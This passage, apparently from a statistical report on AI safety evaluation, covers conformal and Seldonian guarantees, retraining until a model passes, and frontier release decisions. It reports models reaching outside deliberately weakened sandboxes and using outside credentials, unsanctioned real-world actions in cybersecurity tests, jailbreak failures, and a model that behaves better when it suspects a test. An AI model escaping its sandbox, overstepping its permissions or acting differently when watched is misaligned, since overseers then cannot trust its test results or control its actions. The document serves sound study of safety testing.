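A higher β can make the average loss fall and then rise again, so the original theorem of conformal risk control doesn't apply. The replacement bounds the expected loss by

τ + max(τ, B − τ) × η,

where η is the average relative change in β when one calibration record replaces another. With τ = 10%, B = 1 and η = 5%, the bound is 14.5%. Some term of this kind is necessary. For the version of the method that adjusts a loss instead of a policy, the researchers construct an example whose expected loss is one and a half times the limit. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, that stability is what makes the original theorem work and that monotonic losses are just one way to get it.

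The theorem also assumes exact weights, which require too much computation after several rounds of updates. The researchers approximate them by treating all past records as draws from one mixture of the earlier policies, and they estimate the largest possible weight from a sample, which may miss it. The distribution of questions must stay the same, and the user must know that the old policy meets the limit. If it doesn't, even the procedure's most cautious output breaks the limit, because that output is the old policy.

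### Four experiments

The experiment closest to the hospital's chatbot concerns medical question answering, but it adjusts a threshold rather than a policy. It uses about 4,850 questions from four sets of medical questions. GPT-3.5-Turbo had answered them, GPT-4o had split the answers into claims, and GPT-3.5-Turbo had checked each claim against a reference answer. The procedure deletes claims in which the model has low confidence and limits the share of the remaining claims that are false. This share can rise as the threshold gets stricter. For example, if an answer has three true claims and one false one, deleting two of the true claims raises the false share from 25% to 50%.

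The researchers tried 20 limits between 0.5% and 10%, each on 25 random splits. The average share of false claims stayed at or below every limit, and the method kept at least as many true claims as Learn then Test did, often many more. Part of that advantage comes from the method's weaker guarantee, since Learn then Test has to leave a margin that makes violations rare. The averages also don't show how many of the 25 splits broke each limit.

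The second experiment tested policy control itself. A model chose which records to learn from in three data sets, which covered robot arms, aircraft wings and medical spending. The researchers made up a rule that put some records off limits. Policy control kept the rate of forbidden choices at the 20% limit over ten rounds, and in some cases the model also predicted better than one without the limit. The experiment began with about ten calibration records, whereas a held-out test at δ = 5% would need at least 14 clean results to certify a rate of at most 20%.

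In the third, a language model with 14 million parameters proposed sequences of 32 symbols, as a stand-in for designing proteins, over 20 rounds of training. Without control, more than 80% of its proposals were soon invalid. Policy control kept the share of invalid proposals near the chosen limit, and limits above 60% gave slightly better final results than no limit, probably because fewer attempts were wasted. A limit that allows 60% failures may be acceptable when a failure only wastes laboratory work, but not when it harms patients.

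The fourth searched for the highest point of a two-dimensional function with forbidden regions. Policy control kept the violation rate well below the 40% limit at all three levels of randomness in the search. The standard method's violation rate was much higher at each level, and policy control's solutions were about as good as the standard method's or slightly better.

### Can a Seldonian procedure regulate someone else's model?

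*Conformal Policy Control* presents its ability to regulate a third party's model as its greatest difference from Seldonian algorithms. The contrast holds for the algorithms that Thomas and colleagues published. If the rented chatbot gives dangerous advice on 0.3% of questions, their safety test will almost always reject it, and the hospital will have no chatbot to use. If a nurse read the most suspicious answers, the same chatbot might stay well within the 0.1% limit.

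The Seldonian framework can apply to models that other people trained, because its chance constraint covers whatever the procedure a returns, and a can include calibration. Let a(D) be the rented chatbot together with the threshold that Learn then Test selects on data D. The guarantee of Learn then Test is then exactly the chance constraint Pr(g(a(D)) ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − δ, and returning nothing is No Solution Found, so Learn then Test is a Seldonian algorithm.

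A developer could test blended policies in the same way, by listing values of β in advance, computing a high-confidence bound on the reweighted loss for each, and testing them from smallest to largest until one fails. Hoeffding's inequality applies because the cap limits the weights. In the three-answer example, the largest weight at β = 2 is 2.86, so the test would need about eight times as many records as an unweighted one for the same margin. It would still give a 1 − δ guarantee for a third party's model.

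Whether a guarantee holds on average or with a stated confidence therefore matters much more for the mathematics than whether the adjustment comes before or after training. *Conformal Policy Control* also notes the difference between these two kinds of guarantee, and says that neither strictly dominates the other.

### What each approach gains

Limiting a model after training can reduce the quality of the result. Adjusting a single setting can produce only the models along one path, and the best acceptable model may not be among them. Sometimes it is. In the hiring example, the employer could multiply the finished line's predictions by 1.425 and get the permitted slope of 0.95, the same line that constrained training would find. But closing the gap in predicted grades took new weights on nine exams, and a single multiplier allows far less adjustment. Similarly, calibration can make a chatbot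 send more of its answers to the nurse, but improving those answers requires training.

Seldonian procedures can also report that they found no acceptable model. Conformal risk control always returns a setting, because it assumes that the most cautious one is safe. That assumption is harmless if the most cautious setting sends everything to the nurse, but risky if it falls back on an old model that nobody has tested properly.

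Calibration after training is easier to reuse, because a user who wants a stricter limit can recalibrate in minutes and the same two policies can serve users with different limits. Its advantage with closed models depends on the method. A threshold on warning scores requires only the model's answers, but policy control requires the probability of each answer under both policies, which a company that sells access to a chatbot may not provide.

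The savings in data come mostly from accepting a guarantee that holds only on average. With no violations in the records, the average guarantee can support a limit of 0.1% after 999 cases, compared with 2,995 for 95% confidence. A company that calibrates thousands of separate products may reasonably accept this because its good and bad calibrations offset each other, but a hospital with one chatbot has no such averaging.

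### Calibrating language models

Strict limits often cannot be certified for language models. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) studied 716 combinations of model, data set and confidence score, using six open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters on tasks such as question answering and data extraction. For limits below 20%, Hoeffding's inequality certified 51 combinations, while a bound that uses the observed variance certified 72 and the best method certified 80. Informal rules for when a model should abstain missed their targets in 7.5–12.5% of settings.

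Averages can also hide rare harms after training. An AI agent that sends an email fills in a recipient, a subject and a body, and an attacker gains most by changing the recipient. If recipients make up 2% of all the fields an agent fills in, the agent could get every recipient wrong and still meet an overall error limit of 5%. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) therefore sets a separate threshold and limit for each type of field, and pools the rarest types because they have too few examples to calibrate alone. In tests with six language models, its method met the separate limits more consistently than the other methods.

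Several methods filter a model's output. *SAFER* (2025), for example, samples answers and then filters them under a risk limit. Deleting false claims can leave text that reads badly, and asking a language model to repair it can introduce new false claims. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) avoids these problems by making reliable answers more likely to be generated, which is similar to blending policies.

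Some systems contain several models, with a small one answering easy questions and passing the rest to larger ones. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (2026) examines how independent checks of each stage, made after the developer has selected a policy, can control the risk of the whole system. This makes conformal methods more like the separate safety test that Thomas and colleagues put at the end of training.

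Calibration is hardest for models that keep learning in use, because each update depends on earlier answers and the data are no longer exchangeable. *Conformal Selective Acting* (Khosravi, 2026) recomputes the evidence for every threshold after each round and lets the model act only where the evidence supports the limit. The guarantee holds simultaneously for all rounds of a single deployment. The experiments included 10,300 rounds with models that were updated as they ran. Of the ten methods compared, this was the only one that stayed within its limit throughout every test without refusing to act altogether.

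## Retraining until a model passes

A developer whose chatbot fails its safety test will usually change something and train again. Each attempt with a Seldonian procedure ends in a model or in No Solution Found, and δ limits the probability that a single attempt returns a model that breaks the behavioural limit. If the developer keeps retraining until a model passes, the probability of releasing a violating model can be far higher than δ.

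### How a 5% failure rate can produce 85% bad models

Suppose a training method can produce 1,000 different chatbots, of which 990 violate the behavioural limit and 10 comply. Each training run produces one of them, all equally likely, and the developer gives it a fresh safety test. A chatbot that violates the limit has a 5% chance of passing, and one that complies has a 90% chance.

In 100,000 runs, the developer would train about 99,000 violating candidates, of which 4,950 would pass, and 1,000 compliant ones, of which 900 would pass. The procedure returns a violating chatbot in 4.95% of runs, so the chance constraint holds at δ = 5%. But it returns only 5,850 chatbots, and 4,950 of them, or 85%, violate the limit. The 4.95% is a share of all runs, including the 94,150 that end in No Solution Found, while the 85% is a share of only the runs that return a model. The test rejects 95% of violating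 candidates, as designed, but most of the returned chatbots are still violating ones because the developer trains 99 violating candidates for every compliant one.

If the developer makes only one attempt, the hospital will probably get no chatbot. If the developer retrains until a model passes, which takes 17 runs on average, the hospital always gets a chatbot, but the probability that it violates the limit is 85%, which is therefore the failure probability of the whole procedure.

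Pollanen (2026), in *The Price of Correlated Tests*, gives the general formula. If there are Ω violating candidates for each compliant one, and the two kinds pass with probabilities q and σ, the share of compliant models among those that pass is

1 / (1 + Ωq/σ).

With the same test, the result depends heavily on how good the training method is:

| Candidates that comply | Runs that return a violating model | Runs that return any model | Violating share of returned models |
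|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.95% | 5.85% | 85% |
| 10% | 4.5% | 13.5% | 33% |
| 50% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 0.5% | 81.5% | 0.6% |

A hospital needs the figures in the last column, as does a regulator who approves models one at a time. The rate per run is useful to a regulator who wants to limit how many violating chatbots a developer puts on the market. With δ = 5%, a hundred runs would produce an average of at most five violating chatbots.

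Calculating the last column exactly requires knowing how many candidates comply. But a developer who logs every attempt can estimate the pass rate, and then divide δ by it to estimate the upper bound from the first section. If half of all runs pass, at most 10% of returned models violate the limit. If only 6% pass, most of them could violate it. A long series of failures therefore makes it more likely that the model that finally passes violates the limit, because it suggests that few candidates comply. If half of them complied, the probability of 16 failures in a row would be only about 1 in 30,000.

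### When nobody has proved the test's error rate

A stricter test would fix the problem in the example. For 99% of returned chatbots to comply, violating candidates would have to pass at most about once in 11,000 attempts, while compliant ones still passed 90% of the time. Under Hoeffding's inequality, a held-out test would need only about three times as much data to achieve this with the same margin.

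Many developers instead require a model to pass a suite of benchmarks, but no theorem limits how often a violating model passes such a suite. Pollanen considers a pool with 100 violating models for each compliant one. Each benchmark wrongly passes 30% of the violating models and wrongly fails 5% of the compliant ones. If the benchmarks err independently, a model that passes eight of them has a 99% probability of being compliant. But similar benchmarks often miss the same flaws. With a correlation of 0.3 between the hidden scores that determine whether a model passes, the developer needs 74 benchmarks for the same reliability. With a correlation of 0.5, the developer needs 5,182, and fewer than one compliant model in ten passes them all.

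These calculations assume error rates that a developer would have to measure in practice. In one of Pollanen's examples, certifying 99% reliability takes about 221,000 models already known to violate the limit, even if none of them passes. Checkpoints from the same training run don't automatically count as separate models. No developer is likely to have that many, so the known error rate of a held-out test is a major advantage.

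### What another attempt costs

Thomas and colleagues point out that the limit of kδ for k rounds of policy improvement also applies to k runs of any other Seldonian algorithm. For twenty runs with δ = 5%, the limit is 100%. If the runs are independent and each fails with probability 5%, the probability of at least one failure is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

In *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*, Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) simulated a search through 100 candidate upgrades that were all slightly worse than the limit allowed. When each candidate had to pass a test at the 5% level, the search released a harmful upgrade in 97.5% of trials. When the researchers divided the 5% by the number of candidates, the rate fell to 3.0%.

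Dividing δ helps only if the test requires evidence of safety. Some developers release an upgrade unless they detect significant harm, so noisy data make an upgrade more likely to pass. Dividing the error rate makes passing even easier, because blocking a release then takes stronger evidence. In a simulation with 32 categories of task, a harmful upgrade passed under this rule 99.7% of the time, compared with 2.6% under a test that required evidence of safety in every category.

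For the hospital's limit of 0.1%, a developer who wants up to twenty attempts could choose among these plans. Each requires a test with no dangerous answers:

| Plan | Test questions needed | Probability of releasing a violating chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh questions each time, 5% per attempt | 2,995 per attempt, 59,900 in all | Up to 64% |
| Fresh questions each time, 0.25% per attempt | 5,989 per attempt, 119,780 in all | At most 5% |
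| Same questions each time, 0.25% per attempt, developer learns only "pass" or "fail" | 5,989 in all | At most 5% |

Fresh questions keep the chance of passing a bad chatbot at 5% per attempt, but they don't limit the total chance over twenty attempts. Dividing δ by twenty keeps that total within 5% and only doubles the length of each test. The longer test also rejects more good chatbots: one with a true rate of 0.01% fails it 45% of the time, compared with 26% for the shorter test.

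The third plan is valid, although it looks like cheating. Suppose the developer stops at the first pass and learns from each failure only that the model failed. The second candidate is then whatever the developer would have trained after one failure, and the third is whatever they would have trained after two. The test questions don't influence any of these candidates, so Boole's inequality applies as if the developer had fixed all twenty candidates in advance. The plan is no longer valid once somebody reads the dangerous answers and trains the chatbot to avoid them.

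Retraining is a natural response to a failed test. The developers of a small Turkish language model did something similar by accident when they added training examples that used the exact questions from a test. *ufakzeka-1* (2026) reports that "the score had gone up exactly as the measurement got worse". *ufakzeka-karar* (2026) describes a more careful response. After test results revealed that another Turkish model was relying on a shortcut, its developers committed to a new protocol in writing before retraining, and afterwards marked the affected scores as "shaped by reading the test results". These steps don't restore the guarantee, but they show readers which scores to distrust.

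If a developer doesn't know in advance how many attempts there will be, they can give attempt k an error rate of δ/(k(k + 1)). These rates add up to δ over an unlimited number of attempts. The hospital's chatbot would need 3,688 clean answers on the first attempt, 9,032 on the twentieth and about 16,800 on the thousandth, and each attempt would need new questions.

### Looking at the results early

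Evaluators can also give a chatbot another chance without retraining it, by adding questions to an inconclusive test until the chatbot passes. This raises the error rate of an ordinary test. A confidence sequence avoids this problem. It is a series of confidence intervals, one for each sample size, that are all correct at once with probability 1 − δ. Thomas and colleagues suggest that confidence sequences could also help limit the total failure probability to δ over any number of runs.

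One way to build such a test is to bet against the claim that the chatbot's rate of dangerous answers is 0.1% or more. The evaluators start with a stake of 1 and multiply it by about 1.0008 after each safe answer and by 0.2 after each dangerous one. If the true rate is exactly 0.1%, the stake stays the same on average, and if the rate is higher, it shrinks on average. In either case, by Ville's inequality, the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, so the evaluators can pass the chatbot as soon as the stake reaches 20.

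A chatbot with no dangerous answers passes after 3,743 questions, 25% more than in the ordinary test. But a dangerous answer no longer makes the chatbot fail; it adds about 2,000 questions to the test. A retrained chatbot still needs its own bet and its own share of δ.

The reusable holdout instead lets a developer ask many questions about one held-out data set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) presents an algorithm for this called Thresholdout. When the developer asks for a model's average score, the algorithm compares the averages on the training data and the held-out data. If they roughly agree, it returns the training average, which reveals almost nothing about the held-out data. Otherwise, it returns the held-out average plus random noise and uses up one unit of a fixed budget. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the number of bad hypotheses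 that the reusable holdout can handle grows only with the square of the size of the held-out set.

The noise makes this method a poor choice for rare harms. Suppose the budget is ten units, and no single record may change the probability of any answer by more than about 10%. Under the algorithm's privacy formula, a developer who can tolerate noise of half a percentage point needs 40,000 held-out records. For a limit of 0.1%, the noise should be no more than about 0.01 percentage points, so the developer needs two million records.

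### Error budgets for systems that modify themselves

Some AI agents improve themselves by revising their own prompts, tools or training settings. Each revision they accept may be a mistake, and later revisions build on earlier ones. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, which changes its own program only after proving that the change is useful. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) replaces the proof with a statistical test. The kth tested change gets part of a total error budget δ, for example δ/(k(k + 1)). The probability that the system ever accepts a change that isn't an improvement is then at most δ. The system must not be able to alter the evaluator, the test data or the record of the remaining budget.

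In one experiment, a program adjusted its settings for a numerical calculation over 40 rounds, and the researchers ran this 2,000 times. When the program accepted any change that looked better in a quick trial, 76.5% of the runs included at least one change that was not an improvement. With the error budget, none did. The share of problems the program finally solved rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but this took about nine times as many evaluations. Testing every change at the 5% level, with no limit on the total chance of error, also produced no errors and took slightly fewer evaluations than the error budget.

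On synthetic data, the total budget cut the share of series with an error from 3–4% to about 0.2%. Nearly all the errors it prevented involved changes with no effect, but final performance was lower than with separate 5% tests. In a third experiment, an image classifier went through two rounds of further training. The system accepted the first change, which improved accuracy by about 12 percentage points, and rejected the second, which made almost no difference. This shows the procedure can run on a real learning system, but two attempts are far too few to measure an error rate.

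A shrinking error budget also makes real improvements harder to accept. In one calculation by Wu and colleagues, a useful change passes 28.7% of the time at an error level of 5%, but only 4.6% at the level left for the tenth attempt. They prove that if each test can yield only a limited amount of evidence, the expected number of accepted changes is finite, so the system eventually stops changing.

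Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, instead limit the expected share of accepted updates that are unacceptably bad. This is close to the 85% in the chatbot example, but a series with no accepted updates counts as zero, so the measure for a single run would be 4.95%. It is more informative for a long series with many accepted updates. Their method, TRUST, allows a higher error level after each accepted update, so its error budget runs out more slowly.

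The researchers tested TRUST on agents that answer questions or write code, in six combinations of task and language model, with 30 rounds in each series. When the agents accepted every update that scored higher on the validation data, 46% of accepted updates were not real improvements, compared with 3% under TRUST. Two versions of the method by Wu and colleagues accepted almost no updates. Yet accepting every apparent improvement raised scores by an average of 23.6 percentage points, slightly less than TRUST's 24.8. Agents that accepted every apparent improvement gained faster at first but then lost some of their gains, and TRUST later overtook them.

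The 3% figure also makes the guarantee for TRUST look stricter than it is. The experiments allowed up to 30% of accepted updates to be bad, and counted an update as bad only if it lowered the score by at least 10 points, so five accepted updates that each lowered it by nine points would not count. TRUST also needs a correction for overfitting because it reuses validation data, and Gao and colleagues have no way to determine from the data how large that correction should be.

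Drug regulators call this kind of gradual decline bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) studied it after the US Food and Drug Administration proposed letting manufacturers update medical software under rules agreed in advance. In the paper's simulations, bio-creep happened regularly under simple approval rules, such as testing each update against the version in use at a fixed error level. Rules that controlled the number or share of bad approvals over the whole series reduced bio-creep and still let most of the useful updates through. The simulations assumed that the patient population stayed the same.

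### A model that is trained only once

A developer who trains a large model once will never do the long series of runs that δ describes, so it is unclear what δ means for that one model. *Abraham Lincoln and confidence intervals* (2024), on a Columbia University statistics blog, contains a blunt version of this objection, applied to confidence intervals. Someone with a single sample and an interval from 0.1 to 0.4 wants to know what those two numbers mean, and a definition based on repeated sampling gives them no way to use the numbers.

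Mayo (2012), in *StatSci and PhilSci*, complains that Bayesian textbooks repeat the standard criticisms of frequentist statistics without mentioning the replies. One of two good replies here is that the guarantee of a held-out test needs much less repetition than critics suppose. The proof holds the trained model fixed and varies only the test questions, so nobody has to imagine training it again. If this particular chatbot violates the limit, it would pass on at most 5% of the possible sets of questions. Evaluators can draw another set if they want to check.

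The other reply is that the long run can consist of different cases. A regulator may deal with hundreds of developers who each train one model for a different purpose. If each uses a procedure with δ = 5%, at most about 5% of these attempts will end in a model that breaks the limit. The regulator can hold developers to the reliability of their procedures because they can demonstrate it, whereas nobody can demonstrate that a particular model stays within the limit without measuring its behaviour exactly.

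The objection still has some force, because the user knows that the model passed and δ doesn't take this into account. In the chatbot example, doing so raises the probability that the model breaks the limit from 5% to 85%. The problem is then less that the reruns are imaginary than that δ averages over all of them, instead of only those in which the model passed.

### What happens when training really is repeated

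Researchers have trained small models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) compared 150 one-billion-parameter models. They came from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two separate safety training runs per pretrained model. The researchers gave every model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, which disguise harmful requests, and recorded how often it failed to refuse each one.

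Two models from the same pretraining run failed on nearly the same prompts, with a correlation of 0.984. With different pretraining runs on the same data, the correlation fell to 0.811. Changing the data as well lowered it slightly further, to 0.779. When two models came from different pretraining runs, the same attack template, out of 91, was the most effective against both in only 27% of pairs.

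The overall failure rate depended more on the choice of data, which explained 49% of the variance between models. The pretraining run explained 32% and the safety-training seed 19%, though all three estimates are uncertain. About half of the variance therefore came from the pretraining run and the seed, which a developer would regard as chance. No model in this study had more than a billion parameters, and larger models might vary less.

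Two smaller studies also found differences between seeds. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) compared sets of five models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and found substantial variation in harmfulness in some cases. In *ufakzeka-1*, three seeds of one training recipe produced 46, 30 and 59 failures on a test of the model's identity. If the test had allowed up to 40 failures, a developer could have passed just by changing the seed.

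Searching through seeds is legitimate if some seeds produce safer models, because retraining can then find one of them. If the results differ mostly because of noise in the test, retraining only finds a model that passed by luck. In both cases, a final test on fresh questions, with δ divided among the attempts, keeps the probability of returning a model that breaks the limit to at most δ.

Variation between seeds also means a certificate for one model doesn't apply to a retrained version. Wu and colleagues also distinguish certifying a finished model from certifying the training method that produced it. To show directly, with 95% confidence, that a training method produces violating models at most 5% of the time, a developer would need 59 independent runs without a violation, which would cost too much for a large model. The developer can achieve the same limit with a single run by adding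 a held-out test to the procedure.

### A Bayesian bound on harm

A Bayesian can answer the hospital's question about its own chatbot. In the example, the prior probability that a new chatbot complies is 1%, because 1% of candidates do. The 85% is the posterior probability that the chatbot violates the limit, given that it passed. If the developer had assumed that half of the candidates comply, the same test result would have given a posterior of 5%. The prior therefore matters more than the test, and a developer who is paid only for finished chatbots has a reason to choose an optimistic prior. If the prior is correct, the posterior remains valid even after a search over many models, because the prior already accounts for how many of them are bad. Such searches were the main problem with constraints based on belief.

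Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, propose a more cautious use of Bayesian reasoning. Their system considers many theories of how the world works, updates the probability of each as data arrive, and blocks an action if any sufficiently plausible theory predicts too much harm. It ranks the theories from most to least probable. A theory counts as plausible if its probability is at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Their main theorem states that if

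α < δ × prior probability of the true theory,

then with probability at least 1 − δ,

true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory,

for every action and at every time. The data don't have to be independent, so the theorem can cover an agent whose own actions affect what it observes.

The proof resembles the one for the betting test. The reciprocal of the true theory's current probability does not rise on average as data arrive, so the probability that it ever reaches 1/δ times its starting value is at most δ. The true theory's probability is therefore unlikely to fall below δ times its prior, and a small enough α keeps the theory among the plausible ones.

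The bound depends heavily on the prior. If the true theory has a prior probability of one in a thousand and δ is 5%, α must be below 0.00005. The system then has to consider theories that are very improbable given the data, and some of these will predict harm from harmless actions. If the true theory has a prior probability of zero, the theorem gives no bound.

The experiment by Bengio and colleagues shows this trade-off. An agent repeatedly chose among ten options with unknown rewards, and an episode ended in an explosion if a reward was too high. With 1,024 equally likely theories, a guarantee at δ = 5% would again need an α of about 0.00005. When α was near zero, the system blocked almost every action, which prevented most explosions but earned little reward. When α was near 1, it blocked few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as a simpler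 system that averaged all the theories' predictions.

A frequentist can reply that this theorem also has a δ, which is a probability over the data that the true theory could have produced, so the bound also describes how often a procedure works. In practice, the two methods require the developer to assume different things. A held-out test requires test questions that are representative of those in use, but no theory of why a chatbot goes wrong. The Bayesian bound requires a prior that gives enough weight to the truth, but it can assess a particular action in a situation that no test has covered.

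So far, the Bayesian bound is also much harder to compute. Realistic systems would need neural networks to estimate the probabilities of the theories and to find the most worrying theory that is still plausible, and the theorem doesn't cover errors in those estimates. Bengio and colleagues list this among their open problems, along with the danger that the agent learns to exploit such errors.

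## Deciding whether to release a frontier model

The hospital's contract specifies a behavioural limit, a failure probability and a test of known length. Decisions about frontier models, the most capable AI models, use looser terms. On 9 November 2026 Anthropic, the US company that develops the Claude models, released Claude Mythos 5.2. It also published a system card, a developer's report on its tests of a new model, and rated the risk of catastrophic misbehaviour as "low" without attaching a probability to that rating.

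Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes two products that use the same model. Fable 5.2 is available to everyone and has strong safeguards against misuse in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.2 is available only to approved organisations and has looser safeguards. A chance constraint on the release would have to treat the safeguards as part of the returned model a(D), because the same weights could meet a limit with Fable's safeguards but break it with Mythos's.

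### What 1,800 sandbox tests can support

AI agents often work in a sandbox, a closed environment that limits which files and networks they can reach. In one of Anthropic's tests, the sandbox had deliberate weaknesses, and Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside it in 3.1% of scenarios. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports more than 1,800 scenarios. If there were exactly 1,800, the model used outside material in about 56 of them, and the upper limit on the rate is 3.9% with 95% confidence.

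Suppose Anthropic had set a limit of 5% in advance, with δ = 5%. A model could then pass with at most 74 violations in 1,800 scenarios. The four models for which Faisal reports results would have done as follows:

| Model | Observed rate | 95% upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 3.9% | Pass |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 4.1% | Pass |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | About 6% | No Solution Found |
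| Mythos 5 | 39% | 41% | No Solution Found |

With a limit of 3.5%, all four would have failed. A limit relative to an older model would have been much too easy to meet, since a model that used outside material in a third of scenarios would still have improved on Mythos 5.

The result also depends on what g measures. In a related test called Siren, Anthropic gives models routine tasks in 26 weakened sandboxes, each with something outside it that would help with the task. The newest Claude models reached outside the sandbox in 21–32% of more than 1,700 scenarios, but made unjustified use of what they found, meaning use that no reasonable reading of the task allowed, in only 0.6–1.6%. All of these models would fail a 5% limit if g measured reaching outside, but pass if it measured unjustified use.

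These calculations treat the scenarios as independent, but the 1,700 scenarios share only 26 sandboxes, so they have a lot in common. If results within the same sandbox had a correlation of 0.1, the test would provide only about as much evidence as 230 independent scenarios. The upper limit for a model with an observed rate of 0.6% would then be just over 2% instead of 1%.

Anthropic also tried clear rules about the sandbox, a tool for reporting weaknesses and an automatic check on each action. With all three, unjustified use fell to zero in five of the six models tested. By the rule of three, zero in 1,700 would normally show a rate below about 0.18%. However, O'Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) say in *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* that they also used Siren to tune the automatic check. If they tuned it on the scenarios used for testing, the zeros don't come from held-out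 data, so the rule doesn't apply.

Faisal describes Siren as a check that every new Claude model must pass. O’Rahilly and Kaviani describe it more modestly, as a way to identify concerning behaviour and decide what to address. A Seldonian procedure would need a pass mark and scenarios that represent real use, but Anthropic designed Siren's scenarios to be tempting. Anthropic warns against reading the results as probabilities of harm in real use (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*).

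### Harms too rare to test for

A rate of 3% is easy to measure, but the harms that matter most in a release decision should be far rarer. To show with 95% confidence that a harm occurs in fewer than one use in a million, a developer needs 2,995,731 independent tests without a case. At a billion uses a day, a rate of one in a million would still mean 1,000 failures daily.

A large developer could afford three million tests. At Mythos 5.2's list price of $40 per million output tokens, three million tasks with 100,000 output tokens each would cost about $12 million. It would be harder to write three million realistic tasks that differ enough to count as independent, and to check every result.

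A failure rate of one in a million is far too high if a failure would be a catastrophe. Suppose the developer wants to expect at most one failure in a year of a billion uses a day. The rate then has to be below about one in 365 billion, and showing this takes 1.1 trillion tests with no failures. That is three times the number of uses in the year, and at the same price per test it would cost more than $4 trillion. To be 95% sure of no failure during the year, the developer would need about 58 times as many tests as there are uses.

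Engineers of safety-critical software ran into this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered systems such as flight controls, which must fail less than about once in a billion hours. Three billion hours of failure-free testing would take one computer about 340,000 years, or a thousand computers about 340 years. Butler and Finelli also rejected the popular shortcut of having several teams write the program separately and multiplying the programs' failure rates. Multiplying is valid only if the programs fail independently, and showing that they do takes just as much testing.

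Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian reasoning. If the evaluators start with no particular view about the failure rate and see n uses without a failure, the probability of no failure in the next m uses is roughly

n / (n + m).

If a model gets through a million tests without breaking the limit, it has a 50% chance of getting through the next million uses without breaking it. Its chance of getting through a day with a billion uses is about 0.1%. Evaluators who start out more confident in the model will calculate higher chances, but that confidence has to come from something other than the tests, such as a proof or experience with similar systems.

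It can also be unclear which population a rate describes. In 2026 Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents, or one in 47,000. The scan had missed some relevant transcripts, which contained a fourth. A broader search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as serious, or one in 120 million. All four came from tests by one partner, whose faulty set-up had connected the models to the internet.

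The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, found a far higher rate. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in 9 of the institute's 43 test runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, and the cybersecurity safeguards were off. Even if the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. These rates are all correct for the situations they cover, so ε is meaningful only once the developer has said which situations it covers.

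### Extrapolating from a few thousand prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict failures too rare to appear in a test. Even if a model never gives a harmful answer in testing, the developer can often estimate the probability that each prompt would produce one. The highest of these probabilities then indicate how likely the worst prompt will be to produce a harmful answer when many more people use the model.

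The method converts each p to a score, −ln(−ln p), and looks at the highest scores. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with events such as record floods, suggests that these scores rise linearly with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit a line to a small sample and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 prompts typically has a probability of 10⁻⁹ of producing the harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁶. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by a third again with every further factor of ten:

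| Number of prompts | Probability of harm for the worst prompt |
|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁹ |
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ |
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 0.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.7% |

A developer who tested 1,000 prompts would almost certainly see no harm, but could predict that users will see some after release.

The forecasts worked well over up to three orders of magnitude, for instance from a thousand prompts to a million. Jones and colleagues report that 86% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the risk they later measured. Forecasts this accurate can warn a developer of a problem, but they don't provide a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ, and their errors grow the further they extrapolate. If the exponent in the example shrank by 25% or 40% at each step instead of a third, the forecast for a million prompts would be 0.3% or 5%, respectively. Forecasting from 3,000 tests to a billion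 uses a day requires extrapolating by more than five orders of magnitude.

Like HC-RLHF's guarantee, the method also assumes that neither the distribution of prompts nor the model's behaviour changes between test and use.

### When the model recognises the test

Previous sections dealt with changes in the questions people ask. A model that recognises tests can break the guarantee even if the questions stay the same, because it may behave differently when it thinks somebody is evaluating it. Suppose a model suspects a test in a share r of test scenarios, misbehaves at a rate p₁ when it does, and at a rate p₂ when it doesn't. The test then measures

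r × p₁ + (1 − r) × p₂.

If r is 96%, p₁ is zero and p₂ is 10%, the measured rate is 0.4%, but the rate in real use is close to 10% if the model rarely suspects a test there. Running three million tests would only make the estimate of 0.4% more precise, so the model would almost always pass a safety test with a limit of 1%, even with a tiny δ.

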